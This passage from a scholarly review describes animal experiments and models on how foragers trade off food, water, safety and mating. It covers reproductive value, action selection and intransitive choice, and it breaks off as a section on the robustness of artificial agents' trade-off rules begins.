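Abrahams tried to measure the value of courtship in the same way. Ten male guppies could feed at one end of a tank or court a female in a glass jar at the other end. The feeder supplied 6, 12 or 24 mg of food over 24 minutes. The five females weighed from 0.07 g to 1.17 g, and larger females produce more eggs. If six males had shared 12 mg while the other four courted, each feeding male would have got 2 mg, so courting for the whole session would have been worth 2 mg of food. By this reasoning, more food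 should have drawn males away from the female.

The males fed first, and then many of them went to court the female. They never settled into a stable split between feeding and courting. More food led to more courting because the males finished feeding sooner. They also courted more when the female was larger, although the size of this effect depended on the diet.

The amount the males ate before courting varied with the feeding rate, so a strict food-first rule with a fixed target would explain the order of events but not the size of the meal. At the highest feeding rate, most of the males had switched to courting after 5.9 minutes, by which time the group had eaten about 5.9 mg. At half that rate, the same meal would have taken 11.8 minutes, but they waited about 16 minutes and ate roughly 8 mg, a third more. In 53% of trials at the lowest rate, most of the males were still not courting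 when the session ended.

Abrahams suggests that each bit of food is worth less to a male as he fills up, until courting is worth more. A male also burns energy while he waits for food, so he needs to eat more from a slow feeder to reach the same condition. Abrahams devised this explanation after seeing the results. If it is right, the value of courtship measured in food changes within minutes as the male eats.

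### Paying with cold

In 1983, Michel Cabanac and Kenneth Johnson gave rats ordinary food in a warm shelter and put tastier food at the end of an alley kept at −15 °C. The rats went into the cold for the tastier food. In *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l’aliment sur le comportement alimentaire* (1988), Swiergiel and Cabanac also made rats expose themselves to −15 °C to get food, and they describe this as extreme cold for a rat.

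This rules out a strict priority for warmth over taste, at least for rats that can return to a warm shelter. But a test at one temperature shows only that the food was worth more to the rats than the discomfort of that trip. To find the exchange rate between the two, an experimenter would have to lower the temperature or lengthen the trip until the rats stopped going. Cabanac later argued that animals compare such different things by the pleasure they give.

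### Changing prices and budgets

Economists have a more systematic method, which is to give an animal a budget and change the prices. A rat might have 40 lever presses to spend on food and water, with each unit costing one press. The experimenter then doubles the price of food. If the budget stays at 40, the rat is also poorer, so the experimenter can raise it to 60, which is enough to buy 20 units of each at the new prices. With equal weights, the rules predict the following purchases:

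| Rule | 40 presses, old prices | 40 presses, food costs 2 | 60 presses, food costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | any mixture | 0 food, 40 water | 0 food, 60 water |
| Product | 20 food, 20 water | 10 food, 20 water | 15 food, 30 water |
| Minimum | 20 food, 20 water | 13.3 food, 13.3 water | 20 food, 20 water |
| Food strictly first | 40 food, 0 water | 20 food, 0 water | 30 food, 0 water |

If the rat maximizes a weighted sum of food and water, it spends its whole budget on one of them unless their prices are in the same proportion as their weights. If it maximizes the minimum of the two, a compensated price change doesn't affect its choice, because extra water is useless without extra food.

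Kagel, Battalio and colleagues (1975), in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, found that animals bought more of a good when its price fell and less when it rose. In *Demand curves for animal consumers*, they later showed that this held even when the experimenters adjusted the animals' budget to offset the price change, which is evidence against the minimum rule. They also found that essential goods were *complements*, meaning that when one becomes more expensive, the animal buys less of the other too. Inessential goods were either independent, so that a rise in the price of one left purchases of the other unchanged, or *substitutes*, so that it increased them.

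The second column of purchases shows that when food becomes more expensive, purchases of water rise under the sum, stay at 20 under the product, and fall under the minimum. Essential goods therefore seem to need a formula between the product and the minimum, which means a negative exponent $r$ in the family of formulas described earlier. Inessential goods need an exponent of zero or more, so a single exponent is unlikely to fit all of an animal's drives.

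The 1975 results also showed that large price changes for essential goods severely disrupted the animals' behaviour, which none of these formulas predicts. A rule that fits small changes may fail when an animal can no longer get enough of something it needs.

*Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio, 1980) describes a similar test in which four pigeons worked for food. Each pigeon first chose its own combination of food and free time. The experimenters then halved its wage but gave it half of its usual food without work, so it could still have the same combination. Working more would have been inconsistent, because it would have led to combinations the pigeon had passed up at the higher wage. All four pigeons worked less. In further tests, pigeons behaved consistently at all but the highest wage, where their behaviour was erratic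 or their preferences had changed.

A weighted sum of food and free time, with fixed weights, would have made the pigeons work either all the time or never. A rule that counted only the lower of the two values would have left their choice unchanged. A formula between these two fits better, although the pigeons' hunger also changed as they ate.

Kagel and Battalio also report a test by Allison and others of whether the size of each batch of work and reward matters. Rats could press a lever 5 times for 5 licks of water, 10 times for 10, or 20 times for 20. When the lever was close to the water, the rats pressed about equally often under all three arrangements. They responded to the number of presses required per lick and ignored the batch size.

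Most of these experiments compare totals over a whole session, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the animals filling up. In *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities*, van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher (2015) also looked at the order of the choices. Eight rats had a daily budget of nosepokes to use on chocolate or vanilla soymilk, and each drink took three to five pokes. The budget and the number of pokes required for each flavour stayed the same for ten sessions, which gave the rats time to learn them.

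The rats reacted differently to price changes when the budget was compensated, even over the same number of choices. They also repeated their choice of the preferred drink more often. These differences appeared early in a session, before the rats could have drunk much more in one condition than in the other. The exchange rate therefore seems to depend on what a rat expects to be able to get, as well as on what it has already consumed.

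### Sugar, salt and brain stimulation

Conover and Shizgal (1994), in *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation*, had rats choose between sugar solution and rewarding brain stimulation. A tube drained the solution from the stomach, so a rat could taste and swallow it without filling up. Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, give results for individual rats. The sugar reward stayed the same while the number of stimulation pulses varied from one two-minute trial to the next.

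One rat worked for trains of 34 and 38 stimulation pulses when there was no sugar, but passed them up when sugar was available. If it had taken any stimulation above a fixed threshold, it would have taken these trains in both cases, so it must have been comparing the two rewards.

The experimenters then combined the sugar with a train of 43 pulses, which the rat liked about as much as the sugar. They had to raise the stimulation offered alone from 48 pulses to 68 before the rat chose it over this combination. The rat clearly valued the combination more than the sugar, but the two values may not add up exactly. If they did, and if value rose in proportion to the number of pulses, the rat should have switched only at about 90 pulses. Either the values don't fully add, or value rises faster than the number of pulses, and these results fit both explanations.

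Changing the rats' needs changed the value of the natural reward but barely changed the value of the stimulation. Rats that had lost sodium after taking a diuretic would give up brain stimulation for salt water, but stopped once their sodium was restored. In another test, the experimenters closed the drain so that sugar accumulated in the stomach. Over half an hour the rats took in about 30 ml, a very large meal for a rat. By the end, one rat no longer preferred sugar and stimulation together to the same stimulation alone, and two others had come to prefer the stimulation alone.

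Weights that depend on the animal's state can produce that reversal, as can a set point, but fixed weights can't. Shizgal and Conover propose that each need first adjusts the value of the rewards that serve it, and that the brain then compares the results on a single scale. They note that nobody had yet tested whether a lack of sodium changes only the value of salt. That experiment would also test Keramati and Gutkin's distance formula, which predicts that a rat short of sodium should value sugar less.

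### Too much of one nutrient or too little of another

An animal that has only one kind of food may have to eat too much of one nutrient to get enough of another. The biologists Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer studied this conflict by giving locusts artificial foods with fixed proportions of protein and carbohydrate. They first measured how much of each nutrient locusts ate when they could mix their own diet, and treated these amounts as the target.

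Suppose the target is 10 units each of protein and carbohydrate, but the only food has three units of carbohydrate for every unit of protein. The locust can't reach both targets, and how much it eats depends on the rule:

| Rule | Protein | Carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate strictly first | 3.3 | 10 |
| Smallest straight-line distance from the target | 4 | 12 |
| Smallest worst error | 5 | 15 |
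| Protein strictly first | 10 | 30 |

Under the straight-line rule, the locust stops eating when it is 6 units short of protein and has 2 units too much carbohydrate. Each further unit of protein would come with three units of carbohydrate, but the protein error is three times as large as the carbohydrate error, so the benefit and the harm balance exactly. Under the rule that minimises the worst error, the locust keeps eating until the shortage and the excess are both 5 units.

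Simpson and Raubenheimer found that migratory locusts, which eat grasses, roughly followed the straight-line rule. Desert locusts raised in crowds, which eat many kinds of plants, ate more of the unbalanced food, so that their excess of one nutrient was about equal to their shortage of the other. Simpson and Raubenheimer suggest that an insect with a varied diet has a good chance of later finding a food with the opposite imbalance, so a surplus is less likely to go to waste. In other species, one nutrient comes close to having priority. Wild spider monkeys, for example, kept their daily protein intake nearly constant and let their fat and carbohydrate intake vary with the available food.

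These experiments could also measure the exponent $n$ in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. With $n = 2$, the formula gives the straight-line rule, and as $n$ grows, it approaches the worst-error rule. With $n = 4$, the locust would eat 4.6 units of protein and 13.8 of carbohydrate. Estimating $n$ this way assumes that an excess is as bad as an equal shortage, which would need a separate test.

### Reproductive value

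The measured rates vary with hunger, sex, income and diet. McNamara and Houston proposed in 1986 that one quantity, the animal's reproductive value (roughly, its expected future offspring), could explain where these rates come from. McNamara, Houston and Collins define it formally and show that it is a common currency for comparing different actions.

Let $V(x)$ be the reproductive value of an animal with energy reserves $x$. Suppose that over a short period an action brings an energy gain $g$ and a probability $m$ of being killed. A dead animal has a value of zero, so the expected value after the action is

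$$(1-m)\,V(x+g) \;\approx\; V(x) + g\,V'(x) - m\,V(x).$$

$V'(x)$ is the value of one more unit of reserves. The approximation leaves out the product of $m$ and $g$, which is tiny when the period is short. The starting value $V(x)$ is the same for every action, so the best action is the one with the highest

$$g\,V'(x) - m\,V(x).$$

This is a weighted sum of energy and danger whose weights depend on the animal's state. The weight on energy, $V'$, is the value another unit of reserves would add, and the weight on danger, $V$, is everything the animal would lose by dying. The animal should therefore accept up to $V'/V$ of extra risk for each extra unit of energy.

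For example, let $V(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. Its derivative is $V'(x) = e^{-x}$. A risky patch has a gain of 1 and a risk of 0.2 per unit of time, and a safe patch has a gain of 0.4 and no risk.

| Reserves | $V$ | $V'$ | Risky patch | Safe patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
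| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.14 | 0.02 |

The patches are equally good when $e^{-x} - 0.2(1 - e^{-x}) = 0.4e^{-x}$, which gives $e^{-x} = 0.25$ and reserves of about 1.39. Below that level the forager should use the risky patch, and above it the safe one. As its reserves grow, it has less to gain from food and more to lose by dying, so the changes in both weights favour the safe patch.

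The figures are rates, and the forager can change patches at any moment. If it had to stay in a patch for a whole unit of time, the approximation would be too inaccurate. Comparing $0.8\,V(x+1)$ with $V(x+0.4)$ directly lowers the switching point to reserves of about 0.63, which means a forager that can't leave early has less reason to enter a dangerous patch.

The value after a short period, $(1-m)V(x+g)$, is a product of survival and later success. *Modelling and interpreting fish bioenergetics* similarly describes fitness as roughly the resources available for reproduction multiplied by the chance of surviving to use them. A product can correctly describe the whole outcome while a weighted sum correctly describes a small step, with weights that change from one step to the next.

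Other benefits can be added to the same sum. Houston, Fromhage and McNamara, in *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour*, combine trade-offs among energy, injury, death and reproduction. If an action produces $b$ offspring immediately, its worth is $b + gV' - mV$. A hungry male guppy should then feed, because $V'$ is high, and start courting once it has fallen far enough, which is essentially the explanation Abrahams gave.

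Biologists often use simpler currencies, such as energy gained per hour. This is correct when all options are equally dangerous, since $V'$ multiplies every gain by the same number. Houston and McNamara (2014), in *Foraging currencies, metabolism and behavioural routines*, call it a fundamental issue in foraging theory whether any simple currency can characterise how animals forage. Reproductive value is general but hard to measure. This section uses the curve $1 - e^{-x}$ for convenience, but a biologist has to work out the real curve from the animal's chances of starving, being eaten and breeding over the rest of its life. A biologist with enough freedom in choosing the curve could fit almost any behaviour.

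### Minimising risk per unit of growth

The problem is much simpler for some young animals. Suppose a fish must reach a certain size before it can breed, and it doesn't matter when it gets there. Let $x$ now be its size and $g$ its growth rate. Since time alone doesn't change its prospects, $gV' - mV$ is zero for the best option and zero or less for every other. So $m/g$ equals $V'/V$ for the best option and is at least as large for every other. The fish should therefore choose the place with the lowest $m/g$, the risk of death per unit of growth.

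Suppose a fish has to grow by 10 g. In open water it grows 2 g a week with a 4% weekly risk of death, and in the weeds it grows 0.5 g a week with a 1.5% weekly risk. The weeds are safer per week, but the risk per gram gained is 3% in the weeds and 2% in open water. The fish would need five weeks in open water or twenty in the weeds. If the risks are treated as constant rates, its chance of reaching the target is 82% in open water and 74% in the weeds.

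Abrahams reports that Gilliam and Fraser used a version of this rule to correctly predict how much extra food would get young creek chub to feed in a more dangerous place. The fish had a completely safe refuge without food and had to choose where to feed when they left it.

Abrahams compares this rule with the method he and Dill used for guppies, which subtracts a penalty for risk from the benefit of food. Doubling the food everywhere halves every ratio of risk to food, so the ranking stays the same. Subtraction gives a different result, because the food has doubled but the penalty has not. In the guppy experiments the diet level did change the effect of risk, which is evidence against the ratio rule for adult guppies. However, the rule wasn't designed for adults, which can already breed. It also fails for a young fish that must reach its target size before winter, because a late fish has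 worse prospects and should accept more risk to grow faster.

### Telling the rules apart

An animal that refuses every offer may have a strict priority, or it may just need a larger offer. Suppose an experimenter offers a forager up to 10 extra portions of food for one point of safety, and it never accepts. It needs more than 10 portions, but the data can't show whether it would accept 11 or refuse any amount. Shizgal and Conover describe rats that kept pressing a lever for brain stimulation even when this meant missing their only meal of the day. An observer who saw only that would conclude that stimulation had strict priority, but rats chose sugar when the stimulation was weaker.

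An acceptance is more informative, because a single sacrifice of safety for food rules out strict priority for safety, provided the animal notices the sacrifice. An animal that can't tell a slightly dangerous patch from a safe one, or that treats small differences in danger as ties, may choose the patch with more food and still put safety first whenever it sees a clear difference. Raising the danger in small steps would help distinguish these cases from a real trade-off. An animal that ignores only small differences should refuse abruptly at some level of danger, however much food the patch offers, while one that trades safety for food should require more food at each step.

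It is harder to tell a nonlinear formula from a weighted sum whose weights depend on hunger. Both allow the exchange rate to change, and over small steps any smooth formula looks like a weighted sum. The pigeons, for example, might have valued food and free time by their product. Or they might have used a weighted sum at each moment, with a weight on food that fell as they ate, and stopped working when free time became worth more. Both rules could produce the same totals for the session. If a forager had to choose once among patches A, B and C and couldn't divide its day, its choice would separate the two rules, because no weights would send it to B. But most of these experiments let the animals alternate or move about, so a mixture of extreme choices can look like a compromise.

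An average trade-off between food and risk, measured on a group, may not be one that any single animal makes. Four guppies at the risky feeder and six at the safe one could mean that every fish is weighing food against danger, or that four bold fish always use the risky feeder and six cautious fish always use the safe one. Abrahams raises the second possibility but couldn't test it because the fish weren't marked.

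Even if we knew the exchange rate exactly, we wouldn't know how the animal arrived at it. The forager with reserves of 1.39 could follow the simple rule "use the risky patch when reserves are below 1.39" and do as well as one that calculated its reproductive value. This is Spurrett's distinction between a common currency of fitness and one in the brain. We could tell the two foragers apart by changing the environment. If the gain in the risky patch rises from 1 to 2, the best reserve level for leaving it rises to about 2.20, but an animal with the simple rule would still leave at 1.39 until learning or evolution changed the rule.

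Kagel and Battalio recommend this kind of test in general. They doubt that observation can show that an animal or a person makes the calculations an economic theory describes, unless there are cases where calculating and behaving *as if* one calculated lead to different choices. In 1980 they knew of no attempts to find such cases. Rachlin, Green and colleagues, in *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice*, go further and treat demand theory as a definition of utility more than a theory of psychology.

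The brain stimulation experiments come closest to showing a single scale inside the animal, because the pulses bypass the senses and still compete with sugar and salt. Shizgal and Conover argue that crude pulses could hardly mean anything to the brain unless the neurons they excite carry a single quantity, such as how good something is. But the rats were comparing one reward with another, so the experiments don't show whether a rat places danger on the same scale or whether a separate system interrupts its feeding when a predator appears.

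## How animals settle on one activity and when they switch

An animal can rank its options correctly and still behave poorly, because acting on a need weakens that need. Suppose a forager is slightly hungrier than it is thirsty and always acts on the stronger need. After one mouthful of food its thirst is stronger, after one sip its hunger is stronger again, and it keeps switching until both needs are met. *Action selection* is the problem of choosing what to do at each moment, which includes deciding when to stop the current activity.

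The harm from flipping between activities depends on how much time each switch takes. In *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015) score a simulated animal by the sum of its squared deficits when it is interrupted, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forager starts with food and water deficits of 12 units each, removes one unit per minute of eating or drinking, and stops after 12 minutes.

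| Behaviour | Score if switching is free | Score if a switch takes 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Switch after every minute | 72 | 200 |
| Eat the whole time | 144 | 144 |
| Switch once, halfway | 72 | 98 |

Always serving the stronger need is provably the best strategy when switching between eating and drinking takes no time, but it is worse than never drinking at all when switching takes two minutes. The rule for combining hunger and thirst is the same in both cases, so an animal that keeps eating after thirst has become its stronger need may simply be allowing for the time it takes to walk to water.

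### Need and opportunity

An activity's strength depends on opportunity as well as need. In 1975 McFarland and Sibly proposed plotting need, such as hunger, on one axis and the strength of the cue, such as how plentiful the food looks, on the other. A line on this plot joins all the combinations that give the activity equal strength, so a starving animal that sees little food can be on the same line as a slightly hungry one that sees plenty.

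If the animal adds need and cue, the lines are straight and slope downwards, whereas if it multiplies them, the lines are curves that approach both axes without touching them. But the shape also depends on the scales, since taking logarithms turns a product into a sum and straightens the curves. Straight lines therefore support adding only if the experimenter has an independent reason for choosing those scales. Observing what the animal does when the need or the cue is zero is more informative.

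Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, points out that neither rule works for feeding in those cases. His simulated animal instead used need plus need times cue:

| Situation | Need | Cue | Sum | Product | Tyrrell's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with food at its feet | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly starving, no food in view | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hungry, some food in view | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

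If need and cue are added to give the tendency to eat, a full animal keeps eating when the food cue is strong enough. If they are multiplied, a starving animal doesn't search for food when there is no cue. Tyrrell's rule avoids both problems because need alone can produce the tendency, but a cue alone can't. On a map of need against cue, its lines of equal tendency therefore meet the need axis but never the cue axis.

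### Staying with one activity

The cue also helps an animal persist. Tyrrell first calculated drives such as thirst from the internal deficit alone, and the animal dithered, walked past good food and water, and often failed to finish what it started. These problems disappeared when he added the cue, which grows as the animal approaches its goal. At the water's edge, with no food in view, the full-strength cue doubles the animal's tendency to drink, so it drinks until its thirst falls to half its hunger.

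Other models build persistence into the needs themselves. In one that Houston and Sumida published in 1985, performing an activity temporarily strengthens the motivation for it. In an earlier one by Ludlow, the current activity inhibits all the others until one of them overcomes the inhibition. Marshall and colleagues combined feedback with *cross-inhibition*, in which each motivation continually suppresses the other. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the deficits and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the motivations, the first motivation changes at the rate

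$$\dot v_1 = c_1 \dot x_1 + c_2 x_1 + c_3 v_1 + c_4 v_2,$$

and the second follows the same equation with the labels swapped. A dot means a rate of change. A negative $c_3$ makes a motivation decay, and a negative $c_4$ makes the other motivation suppress it. When the deficits are equal and steady, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\dot v_1 - \dot v_2 = (c_3 - c_4)(v_1 - v_2).$$

If $c_3 = -2$ and $c_4 = -3$, inhibition is stronger than decay and the gap between the motivations grows. A gap of 0.1 becomes about 2 after three units of time, so the animal is firmly committed. If $c_4 = -1$ instead, the same gap shrinks to 0.005 over the same time, and a tiny change in either deficit can make the animal switch.

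Marshall and colleagues varied the travel time and the rate of interruption tenfold each. In every case, the best settings had cross-inhibition stronger than decay. All such settings in the range they studied scored within 3% of the best, so the exact values hardly mattered. The best and worst settings differed by just over 12% on average, so the benefit is modest, at least in a model where deficits never grow and each resource meets only one need.

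Marshall and colleagues cite experiments, some on locusts and grasshoppers, in which animals made longer visits and switched less often when food sources were farther apart. This shows that animals take into account the time and effort that switching takes, but it doesn't show how. Houston and Sumida's model and Ludlow's produce such similar behaviour that observers can hardly tell them apart.

### A landscape with two valleys

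A related idea treats motivation as a ball in a landscape, where each valley is an activity and the ball tends to stay in the valley it is in. Mathematicians call such resting places *attractors*. Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics*, give a formula for the height of the landscape. With the valley for hunger near 0 and the valley for thirst near 1, it is

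$$V(\rho) = \rho^2(1-\rho)^2 + a\rho^2 + b(1-\rho)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the ball's position, $a$ is the strength of hunger and $b$ the strength of thirst.

The animal can switch in two ways. If $a$ is zero and thirst grows, the hunger valley becomes shallower and disappears when $b$ reaches 1/8, so the ball rolls to the other side. Random noise can also push the ball over the ridge before then. The average wait for this grows exponentially with the height of the ridge divided by the variance of the noise. If the exponential factor is 50, halving the variance increases it to 2,500.

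This protection against dithering fails when both needs are strong and equal. At $a = b = 1/4$ the valleys merge into one, halfway between eating and drinking, and the animal settles on neither. In one simulation, an agent that needed warmth had to fetch food from a cold region. It set out and turned back several times before it was hungry enough to complete the trip.

### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

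The best test of these ideas in animals is an experiment by Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*. They kept mice short of food and water, then placed each mouse in front of two equally close spouts, one for water and one for liquid food. They salted the food so it would not quench thirst. One odour signalled that both spouts were available, and another that neither was. On each trial when they were available, the mouse received about 5 microlitres from whichever spout it licked first. Each mouse continued for hundreds of trials until it had had enough of both food and water.

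In 22 sessions from 15 mice, Richman and colleagues found that the mice chose the same drink many times in a row and then suddenly switched. When their hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. The pattern fits a constant chance of switching of about 6% per choice, or an average run of about 16. It did not match any of the three simple strategies the researchers compared it with. A mouse with a strict order of needs would take one drink until it was satisfied, then the other. A mouse that always served its greater need would even out its hunger and thirst, then alternate regularly. The third strategy was to choose at random.

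The share of water choices still rose steadily with thirst relative to hunger, although a mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. The researchers measured need by counting the rewards a mouse went on to collect before it stopped, so this measure comes from the same behaviour it is supposed to explain. They avoided this problem by activating thirst neurons directly, for ten seconds at a time, in two mice that were only hungry. Some bursts made a mouse switch to water and others had no visible effect. When mice switched, they kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended.

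The researchers also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in seven mice. In the second before the odour arrived, when the mouse could not know what was coming, about 20% of the neurons carried information about its next choice. These neurons were spread across many brain regions. Their combined activity predicted most choices well but became less reliable just before a switch, as expected if the ball were near the ridge.

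In Richman and colleagues' model, random noise moves the brain's state around a landscape whose valleys deepen with hunger and thirst. With three parameters fitted to the choices, the model reproduced the lengths of the runs and the uneven effects of stimulation. It also predicted that a mouse becomes more likely to switch the longer it waits between choices, even if its needs stay the same. The data fit this prediction, though with a good deal of scatter.

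The effort of travel doesn't directly explain the long runs, because switching took these mice almost no effort. In a second version, freely moving mice had to cross a chamber to collect each reward and passed through the middle every time, so sticking with food saved no walking. They still made long runs. Persistence may be a general habit that evolved where switching takes a lot of time or effort, but the experiment didn't test this. It does show that an animal's exchange rate has to be estimated from the average over many choices, not from a single one.

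### When hunger displaces mating

Needs other than those for food and water also compete. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) put a receptive female into the home cages of 16 male mice for 20 minutes. They tested each male when it was fed and after 18 and 48 hours without food. They also tested each male when it was fed but they had activated neurons that drive hunger, either just before the test or during it.

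Hunger reduced mating only when there was food in the cage. Males then spent less time mating the longer they had gone without food, and the least time when the hunger neurons were active during the test. Without food in the cage, they spent about as much time mating in all five conditions.

This is evidence against Keramati and Gutkin's distance formula, under which hunger should make mating less rewarding even when there is no food. The test is imperfect because it measured time spent rather than how hard the males would work for a mate. Females became less receptive after 48 hours without food, but food was available in that test.

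In every condition, even after 48 hours without food, males ate less when the female was present. They also took longer to eat their first 0.1 grams. If food came strictly first for a starving mouse, the female should not have delayed its first mouthfuls, unless she got in the way. So although the results look like a strict priority for food, a steep trade-off fits better, in which severe hunger makes food worth a lot of lost mating, but not an unlimited amount.

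*Balancing acts*, a review by Korotkova (2026), describes how such a trade-off might arise in the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region that researchers once regarded as a feeding centre. Some of its neurons respond to leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases. Activating these neurons reduces eating in moderately hungry mice but not in mice that have gone without food for a long time. The same neurons promote contact with females even when a mouse lacks food or water. These findings would fit a penalty for ignoring hunger that rises steeply as hunger grows. They would also fit a strict priority for eating that takes over in severe hunger, unless stronger activation reduced eating in severely hungry mice too.

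Korotkova also reports that "transition cells" in this region become active about two seconds before a mouse changes what it is doing. When researchers disrupted these cells' activity, mice became stuck in their current behavior, such as eating or pursuing another mouse. This seems to conflict with Richman and colleagues, who found no region that controls switching and whose model works without one. But they recorded from only a small part of the brain, and they studied switches between two spouts, not between eating and social contact. The hypothalamus might also make switches possible by lowering the ridge between valleys, with noise determining when they happen.

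### Schemes that can compromise

The experiments so far gave animals a choice between separate activities. But one action can serve several needs, and Tyrrell tested whether looking for such actions helps. His simulated animal had to find food and water, control its temperature, avoid predators and hazards, clean itself, reach its den by night and find mates. He scored each scheme for choosing actions by how often the animal mated before it died, averaged over about 1,650 lives in each of four versions of the world.

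| Scheme | All four worlds | World with poorer vision | World with altered movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines preferences from all needs | 8.31 | 3.61 | 13.38 |
| Strongest drive takes control | 6.23 | 3.29 | 8.78 |
| Winner-take-all at every level | 6.11 | 3.48 | 7.79 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | 2.71 | 1.40 | 4.58 |
| Maes's network | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The best scheme extends one by Rosenblatt and Payton. Each need contributes preferences for individual actions, and the animal makes a single decision after these are combined. Suppose there is a hazard to the north and food to the west. If avoiding the hazard is the strongest need and alone determines the action, the animal runs south. If both needs influence the decision, it goes west, which is also away from the hazard. Combining preferences helps here because avoiding a hazard rules out only some directions, so the animal can choose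 among the rest.

The winner-take-all hierarchy is the fairest comparison because Tyrrell built it from the same components as the best scheme. In this version, however, he let only one preference determine each action's strength, and mating fell by about a quarter. In the world with poorer vision, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because an animal that sees little seldom has two things to weigh against each other.

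The ability to compromise did not guarantee success. Tyrrell's first version of the same scheme added up all the preferences for each action, and its animals never mated. Adding the preferences counted hunger three times, as a reason to approach food the animal could see, to approach food it remembered, and to explore. If each of these contributed 0.3 to moving west, and eating food on the spot had a strength of 0.6, the total for moving would be 0.9 and the animal would walk away from its meal.

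Tyrrell fixed this by reducing the preference for actions with delayed or uncertain benefits, and by scoring each action as its strongest preference plus a fraction of its total preference. This winning rule is between a sum and a maximum. With a fraction of one tenth, moving west scores 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.39 and eating scores 0.6 + 0.06 = 0.66, so the animal eats.

The other two schemes failed for different reasons. In Lorenz's model, a reservoir of motivation fills with time, and Tyrrell could not keep its level matched to the animal's actual deficits. Maes's network used on-off sensors, which could not distinguish weak cues from strong ones, and it passed motivation between behaviours in ways that unbalanced the competition. Tyrrell adjusted every scheme by hand and regarded small differences in score as weak evidence. He also did not settle whether his best scheme makes an animal persist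 with an activity for long enough.

### Choices that go in circles

If an animal gives each option a fixed score, its preferences must be *transitive*, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Real choices are noisy, so biologists use a weaker test. If an animal picks A over B and B over C more than half the time in each case, it should also pick A over C more than half the time. Failing this test would be evidence against every scalarisation, whether it used a sum, a product or a minimum.

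Bateson (2002) reports that honeybees in Shafir's experiments and gray jays in Waite's failed this test when their options differed in two attributes. The jays, for example, chose between food rewards that differed in size and in how far into a tube the bird had to go. Shafir's *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) proposes that bees compare options with each other instead of scoring each one separately, though the choices of twelve of the bees fitted both explanations. A rule that ignores small differences on one attribute can produce intransitive cycles, as slack did for the forager. Bateson (2002) also tested starlings with rewards of varying riskiness and found no violations of transitivity overall.

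A cycle of preferences is evidence against fixed scores only if the animal's state stays the same. Schuck-Paim gives the example of a diner who reasonably prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Waite's jays were collecting food to store, so a filling stomach is a less likely explanation for their choices.

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) show in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an animal can choose A over B, B over C and C over A and still maximise its fitness, because the options it has now affect what it can expect in the future. In particular, an option it doesn't choose now may protect it against bad luck later.

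A small example shows how this can happen. A forager sees the same two patches on two successive days and can pick either one each day. It starves unless it collects at least 2 portions in total. Survival is worth 40 points, and a survivor gets another point for each portion. The rich patch always gives 2 portions, the poor patch always gives 1, and the gamble gives 0 or 6 with equal chances. If the forager chooses as well as possible on the second day, its average scores are:

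| Patches available | Start with the first | Start with the second | Forager starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, poor | 44 | 43 | Rich |
| Poor, gamble | 42 | 36 | Poor |
| Gamble, rich | 45.5 | 45 | Gamble |

The forager prefers the rich patch to the poor one, the poor patch to the gamble, and the gamble to the rich patch. It can safely gamble when the rich patch is available, because that patch still guarantees survival after an unlucky first day, while the poor patch does not. The forager still maximises a single number throughout. It scores whole plans consistently, and the cycle in its preferences appears only when an observer treats the first step of each plan as a choice between two patches.

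The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a related result by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in which inconsistent preferences arise from the time each option takes. A property developer who renovates one house at a time can't rule out house A just because house B would be better if those were the only two. A third house with a different renovation time might make A part of the best overall plan.

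These arguments show that a cycle isn't necessarily a mistake, but not why the bees and jays chose as they did. Insurance matters most when rewards vary by chance. The jays' options differed in size and distance instead, so the time each option took seems a more likely cause. An experimenter could test both explanations by training animals to expect a different pair of options after every choice. The animals could then learn nothing about future options from the current pair, so any that cycled only because they were planning ahead should stop cycling.

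## Which rules make artificial agents stable or brittle

An animal's way of trading off its needs has survived many generations of changing conditions, while a designer's rule has often been tested only in the conditions it was tuned for. Five changes are easy to try on paper. In the first, the forager's designer starts recording food in grams instead of portions, at 200 grams per portion, without adjusting the rest of the rule. In the second, the forager's estimates of food, its most important objective, become slightly noisy. In the third, the forager is at a patch with 10 food and 10 safety when a new patch appears with 10.01 food and no safety. In the fourth, the designer forgets to include water. In the fifth, the forager can increase its food without limit by accepting more danger.

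In the table, strict priority ranks food above safety. The threshold rule also puts food first, with a target of 5 portions and no cap on safety. The set-point rule adds up squared deviations from targets of 10 food and 10 safety.

| Rule | Food in grams | Noisy food estimates | New patch | Water left out | Unlimited food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
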